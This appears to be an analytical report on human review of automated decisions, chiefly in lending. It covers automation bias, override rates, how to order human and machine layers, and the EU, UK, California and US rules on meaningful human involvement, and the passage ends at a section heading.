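A reviewer can sign off on a decision without reading the case. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes PxDx, a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. The software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses for the treatment. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches without opening the patient's file.

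Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors had the authority to approve a claim, but that is too little time to judge a medical case.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system speeds up payment for routine procedures and automatically pays most of the claims it reviews, and that because the review happens after treatment, nobody is denied care. This is a fair reply to the charge that PxDx stopped people from being treated, but a denial after treatment can still leave the patient with the bill. The timings don't show how many denials were wrong. A simple mismatch of codes may be a good reason to refuse payment, in which case Cigna could have let the software refuse it openly and had its doctors spend their time on appeals.

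### What might keep reviewers alert

In June 2026, American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reported growing concern among banks about bored staff who miss the mistakes of models that are usually right (Crosman, 2026). In an April survey of 230 bankers by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells compliance software, 34% named automation bias as a concern. Suggestions in the article include rotating staff and planting errors in the work they review.

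The simplest remedy is to show the source beside the output, such as the payslip line from which the model took the income. An experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited in *Is That Clear?*, found that explanations made people rely more on a language model, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. Earlier research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This finding fits the LSAT results and suggests that the lender should make answers quicker to check before adding longer explanations.

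Planting errors, also called seeding errors, is a way to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch and to make mistakes less rare. Airports already insert fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage for both reasons. In later visual search experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again. This evidence is encouraging but indirect for lenders, because a loan file is very different from a suitcase.

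The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If they are all absurd incomes, such as $900,000 a month, underwriters will learn to catch those and may still miss two swapped digits. The lender also has to remove every planted error before a decision goes out. It has to tell staff about the tests too, because secret tests could make them defensive.

A time floor stops reviewers from signing off on a case until a minimum time has passed. It would have prevented Cigna's 1.2-second denials, but a reviewer can wait out the two minutes without reading the case. The pathology experiment only partly supports a floor, because time pressure affected the size of the experts' mistakes but not how often wrong advice misled them. A floor also wastes time on easy cases. The lender might do better to use decision times as a warning and examine a sample of files from anyone who regularly decides in a few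 seconds.

Rotating reviewers between tasks gives them a break when they are tired and prevents one person's blind spot from affecting the same kind of case for years. It also moves people away from work they have learned to do well. The argument for rotation is based mostly on what is known about fatigue, so a lender that tries it should compare how many planted errors staff catch before and after they rotate.

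Martin (2026), in *CommBank research warns against blind trust in AI*, reports that research by the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and MIT recommends slowing staff down with "beneficial friction" to help them avoid over-relying on AI. A trial registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences was recruiting 50 participants in March 2026 to test whether a gentler method, colour-coded confidence signals, reduces automation bias among physicians.

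### What an override rate can't show

Organisations often track how frequently reviewers override the machine. This rate is easy to collect, but it depends on three unknowns:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and f is the share of correct recommendations that they override by mistake. Very different reviews can produce the same rate. Each of these three teams handles 2,000 recommendations and overrides 1% of them:

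| Team | Wrong recommendations | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overridden | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, attentive reviewers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor model, inattentive reviewers | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Middling model, confused reviewers | 100 | 5 | 15 | 110 |

The confused reviewers increase the number of mistakes, since the model alone would have made only 100. A falling override rate is also ambiguous. The model may have improved, or the staff may have stopped paying attention, as in a hypothetical loan team described by the consultancy Deloitte. Setting a target for overrides doesn't help, because reviewers can meet it by rejecting good recommendations.

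The lender can separate the three quantities by combining the override rate with other checks. Suppose underwriters override 80 of 2,000 recommendations, and a second team that doesn't know who decided what finds that 60 of the overrides were right and 20 were wrong. The underwriters also catch 60 of 100 planted errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the model made about 100 errors (60 / 0.6), and about 40 got through. With the 20 mistaken overrides, that makes about 60 wrong decisions, compared with about 100 without review.

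This estimate is rough because, with only 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could be between 50% and 69%, so the model may have made between 87 and 120 errors. But the lender can learn far more from it than from the 4% override rate, including that the review has some value.

### Can oversight make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and made an argument in three steps:

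1. The policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. Research shows that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them.
3. The oversight therefore gives false reassurance. It makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate, and shifts the blame for its mistakes from the agencies and companies behind it to front-line staff.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it. Green would then give the public a say in whether the agency may go ahead.

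Review sometimes helps, so the second step is too strong if it means that review never does. People who read the model's reasons on the LSAT questions were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI alone. People and the AI together also identified birds better than either did alone. Michigan's fraud findings held up better when an investigator took part, although the investigator may not be the only reason.

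But these examples don't answer Green's main objection, that organisations rely on review without knowing whether it works. Suppose the lender can choose between a model that is wrong 5% of the time, with human review, and a more expensive one that is wrong 3% of the time, without review. If underwriters catch 60% of errors and add none, the cheaper model leaves 2% of decisions wrong, so it is better. If they catch only 20%, it leaves 4% wrong, and the lender has justified buying the worse system by relying on human review.

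## Should the person or the machine decide last?

Human reviewers overturn some correct recommendations and miss some wrong ones, so it matters whether another step follows their review. The usual advice is to put the machine first and have a person make the final decision. UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Fighting Fire with Fire* proposes this order for academic journals so that expert reviewers spend less time on mechanical checks.

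*Optimal Integration* (Zhong, 2025, *Management Science*) gives a reason to doubt that advice. It models decisions that pass through several layers, each of which can correct existing errors but may also introduce new ones. A layer is higher quality if it corrects more errors relative to the new ones it makes, and higher-quality layers should come later. The same rule applies to people and machines, so it sometimes puts the machine last.

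### Comparing the two orders

A simple version with two layers shows how the rule works. Suppose a share e of cases is wrong when they reach a layer, which corrects a share c of the wrong cases and spoils a share n of the right ones. The share that is wrong afterwards is

(1 − c) × e + n × (1 − e) = n + e × (1 − c − n)

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 loan decisions, 1,000 are wrong. The machine corrects 60% of the wrong decisions and wrongly changes 2% of the right ones, while the underwriter corrects 50% of the wrong decisions and wrongly changes 5% of the right ones.

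| Order | Wrong at the start | Wrong after the first layer | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, then underwriter | 1,000 | 580 | 761 (7.61%) |
| Underwriter, then machine | 1,000 | 950 | 561 (5.61%) |

An underwriter who goes last corrects 290 of the 580 errors that the machine left, but turns 471 of the 9,420 right decisions into wrong ones, so the lender would make fewer errors by stopping after the machine. An underwriter who goes first makes nearly as many right decisions wrong, but the machine then corrects 60% of those mistakes.

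The general rule comes from applying the formula twice. With c₁ and n₁ for the machine and c₂ and n₂ for the person, the final error rates are:

- Person last: n₂ + (1 − c₂ − n₂) × n₁ + (1 − c₁ − n₁) × (1 − c₂ − n₂) × e
- Machine last: n₁ + (1 − c₁ − n₁) × n₂ + (1 − c₁ − n₁) × (1 − c₂ − n₂) × e

The terms containing e are identical, so the initial error rate has no effect on which order is better. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

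c₁ × n₂ − c₂ × n₁

The machine should decide last when this is positive, that is, when c₁/n₁ is larger than c₂/n₂. Here the machine's ratio is 0.6/0.02 = 30 and the underwriter's is 0.5/0.05 = 10.

The initial error rate does affect whether a layer is worth having, because a layer reduces errors only if more than n/(c + n) of the cases reaching it are wrong. That threshold is 9.1% for this underwriter and 3.2% for the machine, so the underwriter helps slightly when 10% of the cases are wrong and does harm when 5.8% are.

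The result reverses if the underwriter is more careful, still correcting only 50% of errors but spoiling just 1% of right decisions, for a ratio of 50. Putting the person last then leaves 3.84% of decisions wrong, compared with 4.24% if the machine goes last. In the earlier example with planted errors, underwriters caught about 60% of wrong recommendations and overturned about 1% of right ones. Their ratio is about 57, so they too would do better deciding after this machine.

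### What the last layer has to be good at

Zhong finds that the last layer might not remove the most errors, because its main job is to avoid adding new ones. For example, the machine cuts the number of wrong decisions by 420, and the careful underwriter who follows it cuts it by only 196.

People should also work differently depending on their place in the sequence. In Zhong's model, people in early layers put in less effort and concentrate on correcting errors, while people in later layers put in more and concentrate on avoiding new ones. Suppose that, by taking extra care, the first underwriter turns 4% of right decisions into wrong ones instead of 5%. This prevents 94 wrong decisions if the underwriter goes last, but only 34 if the machine does, because the machine would have corrected most of the others anyway.

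Zhong concludes that generative abilities make AI more likely to be the final decision-maker. This reduces the need for expensive human work but brings the risk of hallucination, where a model invents facts. Generative abilities probably have this effect because a generative model can propose a corrected decision when an older system could only flag a problem, which raises the share of errors corrected (c). Hallucination raises the share of right decisions spoiled (n). A machine that corrects 60% of errors belongs after the first underwriter if it spoils fewer than 6% of right decisions, but after the careful underwriter only if it spoils fewer than 1.2%.

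When the machine decides last, the first underwriter's review reduces the number of wrong decisions from 580 to 561. At the earlier costs of $60 per review and $4,000 per wrong decision, the lender spends $600,000 to prevent $76,000 of harm. It should drop that review or limit it to cases where underwriters do better than the machine.

### When the layers' errors are related

The formula assumes that a layer corrects the same share of errors whatever their source, but people and machines seem to notice different things. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traced errors through three experiments run by a person and a team of AI agents. The agents often found problems through code and logs, while the person checked whether results made physical and scientific sense. In two of the experiments, the person caught about as many errors made by others as the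 lead agent did.

When the person and the machine miss the same errors, more errors get through, but this doesn't necessarily change the best order. In the first loan example, both layers miss 200 of the original 1,000 errors. If the underwriter noticed only errors that the machine also notices, both would miss 400 in either order. The total for each order would rise by 200, so it would still be better for the machine to decide last.

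The better order can change if the last layer can't detect mistakes that the previous one introduced. An underwriter who goes first turns 450 right decisions into wrong ones, and the machine corrects 270 of them. If the underwriter relied on phone calls that aren't recorded in the files, the machine might correct none. Putting the machine last would then leave 831 wrong decisions, while putting the underwriter last would still leave 761, provided the underwriter can correct the machine's new mistakes as before. The lender should therefore test each layer on the other's mistakes as well as on errors from earlier stages.

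### When some errors cost more

The order with fewer errors can still cost more, because in the earlier example a wrongful refusal costs $4,000 and a bad loan costs $9,000. If bad loans make up 20% of the 761 errors made when the underwriter decides last, those errors cost $3.81 million in total. If bad loans make up 60% of the 561 errors made when the machine decides last, the total is $3.93 million.

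The two costs can also depend on how easily someone can undo the decision, and people may change their behaviour as a result. Professional tennis provides unusually good evidence because many tournaments have given a machine the final decision since 2006. Officials call a ball in or out, and a player can challenge the call. Hawk-Eye, a camera system with a reported average error of 3.6 mm, then confirms or overturns the call in front of the crowd.

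Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 matches played without this review with 589 played with it. These are the errors per 100 calls on balls that landed within 100 mm of the line:

| Error | No review | With review, before correction | With review, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out ball called in | 5.61 | 6.19 | 4.10 |
| In ball called out | 8.28 | 6.27 | 4.92 |
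| Total | 13.89 | 12.46 | 9.02 |

Errors went uncorrected mainly because players had to request a review. Officials also changed how they made their initial calls, favouring "in" when the ball was close to the line. Almog and colleagues suggest that officials wanted to avoid mistaken "out" calls because these stop the rally. If Hawk-Eye reverses one, the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue.

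If officials had kept making the same first calls as before, review would have left 10.20 errors per 100 calls instead of 9.02. The change in their calls therefore made review more valuable, as long as mistaken "in" and "out" calls are equally bad. If a mistaken "in" call were more than about four times as bad as a mistaken "out" call, the change would have made review less valuable.

The tournaments weren't randomly assigned to the two systems. When the researchers compared only tournaments that had used both, the shift towards "in" was smaller and could have been due to chance.

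### When abilities change

The tennis study found no overall sign that people become careless when a machine decides last. After adjustment for differences between matches, the officials' initial error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, which could be chance. But the error rate rose by 7.3 points for serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, so an average can hide a group of cases where people do worse.

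*To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* describes an experiment in which human evaluators added value only when they had both extensive information and the machine's explanations. An underwriter's c and n therefore depend partly on how the lender designs the job.

At a Chinese company that lends to small businesses, loan officers made the decisions until 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back to make the final decision, partly because a cap on interest rates stopped the AI from charging risky borrowers more. Each officer receives the AI's recommendation and meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee handling the application.

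*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,490 of the company's loans from 2024. The average profit was 13,153 yuan under the officers' decisions, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the AI's recommendations. But the officers reduced the value of about 43% of the loans.

The average gain is uncertain because nobody saw what would have happened under the AI's terms. The estimate assumes that borrowers would have been equally likely to default under those terms. Officers also approved larger loans than the AI recommended, at lower interest rates, so some of the extra profit comes from lending more. As a share of the amount lent, the average gain was only about 0.2%.

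The conditions under which officers helped are more useful to another lender:

| What was associated with the difference | Examples | Change in profit, as a share of the amount lent |
|---|---|---|
| Information the AI lacked | Support from the borrower's family, an explanation for a lawsuit | Up by 0.2 to 0.5 points |
| Poor incentives | Officer and borrower share a home town, officer lags behind colleagues in loans approved | Down by 0.6 to 1.0 points |
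| Distrust of the AI, or tiredness | Asking for data the AI had already used, working at peak hours | Down by 0.2 to 1.5 points |

In July 2024 the company began explicitly judging officers on the quality of their loans as well as the quantity. After that, information from the meetings added more value and poor incentives did less damage, but distrust and tiredness did more damage.

These results suggest letting an officer override the AI only after recording a relevant fact that the AI didn't have. The lender could also reverse the order, so that the officer interviews the applicant first and the AI then decides using the officer's notes. Chen and colleagues cite a study of stock analysts by Cao and colleagues that used this order, with human forecasts as an input to an AI analyst. The human input was more valuable for companies with volatile earnings or many intangible assets, such as brands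 and patents.

### What it costs to give a person the final say

Zhong's rule minimises errors and gives no weight to having a person accountable for the decision. In the first loan example, putting the underwriter last causes 200 more wrong decisions than putting the machine last. At $4,000 each, that is $800,000, or $80 per application.

A lender might reasonably pay something to have an underwriter decide last. An applicant can tell an underwriter a fact that nobody thought to ask about, and can ask the underwriter to explain the decision. Some laws also require a person's involvement regardless of error rates. But the lender gets very little for the $80 if the underwriter accepts whatever the machine recommends.

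The lender could let the machine decide last and have an underwriter hear appeals. This gives applicants a way to challenge a decision without exposing every file to human error, though few may use it, as in Michigan.

The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton accepts that letting a human override the machine makes sense for many uses of AI, but argues that for some decisions it will cause more errors and greater liability. The firm's other options for settling a disagreement between the person and the machine include using a compromise fixed in advance and bringing in another person or another machine.

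### A person decides, then software checks for consistency

A final software check can catch some human errors while leaving the decision to the person. Before a letter goes out, software could compare the underwriter's decision with the rest of the file. It might find that a refusal cites an income figure a clerk has since corrected. The software would then return the file with the reason, and the underwriter would change or confirm the decision.

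Suppose the underwriter follows the machine and leaves 761 wrong decisions, as in the first example. The check flags 20% of these (152) and, by mistake, 1% of the 9,239 correct ones (92). If the underwriter corrects 90% of the flagged errors and wrongly changes 5% of the flagged correct decisions, 629 wrong decisions remain.

That is still more than the 561 left when the machine decides last, but a person has made every decision. The cost of giving a person the final say falls from $80 to about $27 per application. Second looks add about $1.50 per application, for 244 of them at $60 each.

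This check and the underwriter's response together correct only 18% of errors, far fewer than either of the main layers. But they turn only about 0.05% of right decisions into wrong ones, so their ratio is around 360 and they go last under Zhong's rule. The ratio depends on keeping the check narrow. If the software also questioned the underwriter's judgement of hardship claims, it would raise many more false alarms, and a tired underwriter might give in to them.

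## When does the law count a human step as a human decision?

In the EU and the UK, whether a loan decision reviewed by an underwriter legally counts as human depends on when the underwriter gets involved, what the underwriter can change, and how far an earlier score has already settled the outcome. If the underwriter's involvement doesn't count, the lender has made an automated decision, and the applicant has extra rights. Suppose the imaginary lender has customers in both places.

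### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that meets three conditions:

1. It is a decision about them.
2. It is based solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict whether they will repay a loan.
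3. It has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

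The lender's refusals can still count as "solely" automated even if an employee signs each one. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the 2017 guidelines from EU data protection authorities require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". The guidelines also treat Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains. The European Commission has since tried to change that reading, but Rijo's October 2026 account still presents the original Article as current law.

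In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over automatic decisions made between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first (quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

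### When the score is itself the decision

A person at the end of a waterfall may act too late for the law to count their step as the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reached this result in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its customers decided whom to lend to.

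The Court disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was automated, and its effect was significant because a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. When a lender "draws strongly" on such a score, producing the score is therefore itself an automated decision.

The Court's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in legal protection. The agency wouldn't owe the applicant an explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

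Suppose the imaginary lender buys its scores from an agency instead of running its own scorecard, and its underwriters refuse 980 of the 1,000 applicants who score below 550. This resembles the facts in SCHUFA, so the score is probably an automated decision even though a person signed every refusal. The agency would then need one of the three exceptions and would have to explain the score. The argument would be much weaker if the underwriters refused only 600, although the Court didn't set a percentage.

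It is less clear whether the ruling covers a scorecard that the lender runs itself. There is no gap to close then, because one company has both the information and the final say. But the Court's broad reading of "decision" doesn't depend on who calculates the score. The answer may rarely matter in practice, because if the underwriters follow an in-house score without considering anything else, their review is token and the lender's final decision is automated anyway.

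The hardest case is one where the score is accurate and careful underwriters nearly always agree with it. Their refusal rate would look the same as that of underwriters who never open the file. The lender should therefore record what underwriters considered besides the score, and be able to produce files in which those factors changed the outcome.

### What the lender must explain

People subject to an automated decision are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court interpreted this right in a case where an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

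The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. A complex formula or a list of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. A better explanation shows how much different personal data would have changed the result. The company also can't refuse to answer by citing trade secrets. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains that the company must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

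The lender's decision table makes such an explanation easy. Suppose an applicant earns $3,000 a month and spends $1,560 of it on debt payments, a ratio of 52%. The lender can explain that it declines ratios above 50%, and that the application would have gone on to scoring if the applicant had earned $3,120 or had debt payments of $1,500. With a scorecard, the lender could explain that a recent missed payment reduced the applicant's score from 615 to 580, below the cut-off of 600.

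A generative model's choice of branch would be much harder to explain, because its written reason might not describe the procedure actually applied. The lender could rerun the case with a higher income to see whether the answer changed, but if the model can give different answers to the same case, the lender would need to run both versions many times to tell whether income made a difference.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

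The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. On 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*).

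A UK lender may therefore make significant decisions automatically if it provides the safeguards. The main restriction is that it can use sensitive data in these decisions only with explicit consent or on narrow legal grounds. This matters when a model reads bank statements, which can show payments to a clinic or a trade union. The risk of using sensitive data is smaller if the model extracts only the income figure and the rules use nothing else.

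Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no person had meaningful involvement in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can define it through regulations that Parliament has to approve.

For now, the most detailed interpretation is the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making). For involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should:

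- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer has to meet these criteria in every case before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. The consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026, with the final version to follow (ICO, 2026), so the criteria are the regulator's provisional view, which a court could reject. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026).

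Applied to the six jobs that people do in a waterfall, the draft gives these results:

| What the person does | Is this meaningful involvement in the decision? |
|---|---|
| Writes the rules | No, because this happens before there is a decision about any applicant |
| Confirms an input | No, if the system then makes the decision |
| Reviews a recommendation | Yes, if the reviewer meets the criteria |
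| Decides the case | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Hears an appeal | No, because the automated decision has already taken effect |
| Audits a sample | No, because most decisions get no check |

A clerk who corrects an income figure can change the outcome of an application, but that doesn't make the decision a human one in law.

How the law treats simple rules is uncertain. The ICO gives the example of a business that decides which payment cards to accept. Software that then rejects a card is only applying a decision a person has already made. A person also set the lender's 50% limit, but the software has to assess each applicant's finances to apply it. The ICO also lists automatic refusal of online credit as an example of a significant effect. It is therefore safer to treat these refusals as automated decisions.

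The safeguards for automated decisions give people information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) suggests that a loan applicant might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The lender must respond to a challenge within one month, or three if the case is complex.

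According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO found that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions about job applicants, with fewer safeguards than they needed.

An applicant can lose rights when a person takes part in the decision. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the new safeguards don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. So if an underwriter reads the file but trusts a faulty score, the applicant can't use Article 22C to contest the refusal. For public bodies, Huq looks to the older Tameside duty, which requires officials to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. That duty could help someone refused a benefit, but not someone refused a loan by a private bank.

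The same Act sets a much weaker test of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome. An official who could reject recommendations but never reads them would therefore count as human involvement under this test, but not under the ICO's.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

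The EU's AI Act regulates how companies design and use AI systems. Its strictest general requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
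- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

The first four appear in the European Commission's *Article 14*, and activeMind.legal reproduces the full list. Article 26 of the Act also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

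The AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but awareness of a bias doesn't prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can supply a warning and an override button, but the lender controls how many files an underwriter has to finish each day. The trial with physicians trained in AI in Pakistan suggests that training may not be enough either.

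Article 14 also differs from Article 22 because it doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. A supervisor who monitors the system and can intervene may be enough.

These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms the dates and reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems was ready.

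Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply do not have to meet them until their design changes significantly, so a lender could keep using an old scorecard for years. The exemption is less dependable for a generative model that its provider keeps updating, since any update might count as a significant change.

### A decision reserved for doctors

Some laws go further and reserve a particular decision for a qualified person. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, health insurers may not let software deny, delay or modify care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

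The law therefore specifies what evidence the reviewer must consider as well as who can review. A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a denial, the average in Cigna's bulk reviews, would have the right licence but couldn't have considered the patient's history. An insurer might reply that denying a claim because its diagnosis and treatment codes don't match isn't a judgement about medical necessity. If a regulator accepted that, these requirements might not apply to such denials.

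SB 1120 is also one-sided, because an insurer can still let software approve care. Doctors therefore spend their time on decisions where a mistake would hurt the patient, but the law does nothing to stop mistaken approvals.

### Comparing the tests

| | GDPR Article 22 | UK Articles 22A to 22D | AI Act Article 14 | California SB 1120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which stage counts | The one that in effect settles the outcome, which may be an earlier score | The taking of the decision, before it takes effect | Any time the high-risk system is in use | The denial, delay or modification of care |
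| What the person must be able to do | Carry out more than a token review | Weigh the evidence and change the outcome, under the ICO's draft | Understand, override and stop the system | Judge the clinical issues from the patient's own records |
| What the organisation must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | How it reached this decision about this person | Nothing to the applicant under this Article, though Article 86 adds a right to an explanation | The clinical reasons for a denial |
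| What the affected person can do | Obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision | The same, with a reply normally due within a month | Nothing under this Article | Appeal to the insurer, then seek an independent medical review |

The explanations and remedies in the first two columns apply only to automated decisions. Other data protection rights, such as access to one's own data, apply whether a person or a system decides. In some countries, separate credit laws also require lenders to give reasons for every refusal.

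### Three versions of the lender

Consider the 2,000 applications that the lender refers to underwriters.

If the lender removes the underwriters and lets software decide, the loan decisions become automated decisions. In the EU, the lender then needs one of the three exceptions. It would probably argue that automation is necessary for the loan contract, which is harder to show if underwriters were handling the same kind of applications last year. In the UK, it can automate the decisions if it provides the four safeguards and respects the limits on sensitive data. From December 2027, the EU will also require someone able to oversee the system, but not necessarily someone to review each application.

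Suppose the lender instead keeps an underwriter who approves every recommendation without reading the file. Its legal position may be worse than with no underwriter. The decisions are still automated under Article 22 and the ICO's draft criteria, but the lender believes they are human, so it probably hasn't told applicants about the automation or given them a way to challenge it. At $60 each, the 2,000 reviews cost $120,000 and provide no legal protection. The time spent on each file and the results of planted-error tests would help show whether a review is a token one, which the approval rate alone can't show.

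The lender's decision counts as human under both laws if an underwriter has the evidence, time and authority to disagree. If the score comes from an outside agency and nearly always determines the result, the agency may still have made an automated decision. In the UK, applicants lose the safeguards for automated decisions when the lender's decision is human. The lender could keep them voluntarily, since it already has to give explanations to applicants it refuses automatically and let them challenge the decision.

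Reviewing all 2,000 of those cases before the refusals go out would cost another $120,000. In the UK, the lender could refuse them automatically and review only the cases of people who ask. If 7% asked, about the share of Michigan's fraud cases that appeals resolved, the lender would do 140 reviews for $8,400. The other 1,860 applicants would have had the right to a human review, but any mistakes in their cases would stand.

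## Who validates and answers for a workflow of mixed components?

Even if the lender's underwriters have the evidence, time and authority that the law requires, the workflow can still be faulty, so somebody has to test all of it and answer for the results. US bank regulators rewrote their guidance on testing models in 2026, and the new guidance treats the parts of a decision waterfall very differently from one another. Suppose the imaginary lender is a US national bank with $50 billion in assets.

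### What the April 2026 guidance covers

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced guidance on model risk from 2011. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13, summarises it.

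Under the guidance, a model is a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. Simple arithmetic doesn't count, and neither do deterministic rules with no such theory behind them. The agencies also left out generative AI and AI agents ("agentic AI"), which they call "novel and rapidly evolving". This is the effect on the lender:

| Stage | Component | Does the guidance cover it? |
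|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the documents | Generative model | No |
| 2. Apply the eligibility rules | Rule engine | Probably not |
| 3. Score the applicant | Scorecard | Yes |
| 4. Judge the middling cases | Underwriter | No, because a person isn't a model |
| 5. Issue the decision and reasons | Template or generative model | No |

The second row includes "probably" because the lender may have chosen its 50% limit by studying past defaults, which would give the rule a basis in statistical theory. But a table with four rows is not complex.

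The guidance would also cover a machine-learned score, since it still applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. FinRegLab (2026), a research organisation, expects such scores to reduce mistaken refusals and bad loans, but warns that lenders need new ways to validate them.

The new guidance is also much less demanding. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the 2011 version called for banks to review each model at least once a year and for boards to approve model policies annually. The 2026 version sets no timetable. A bank decides how much to test a model based on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions depend on it. The lender's scorecard settles 7,000 of 10,000 applications without a person, so its exposure is high.

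The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A bank's general duties to manage risk also still apply to the components the guidance excludes.

### Errors at the joins

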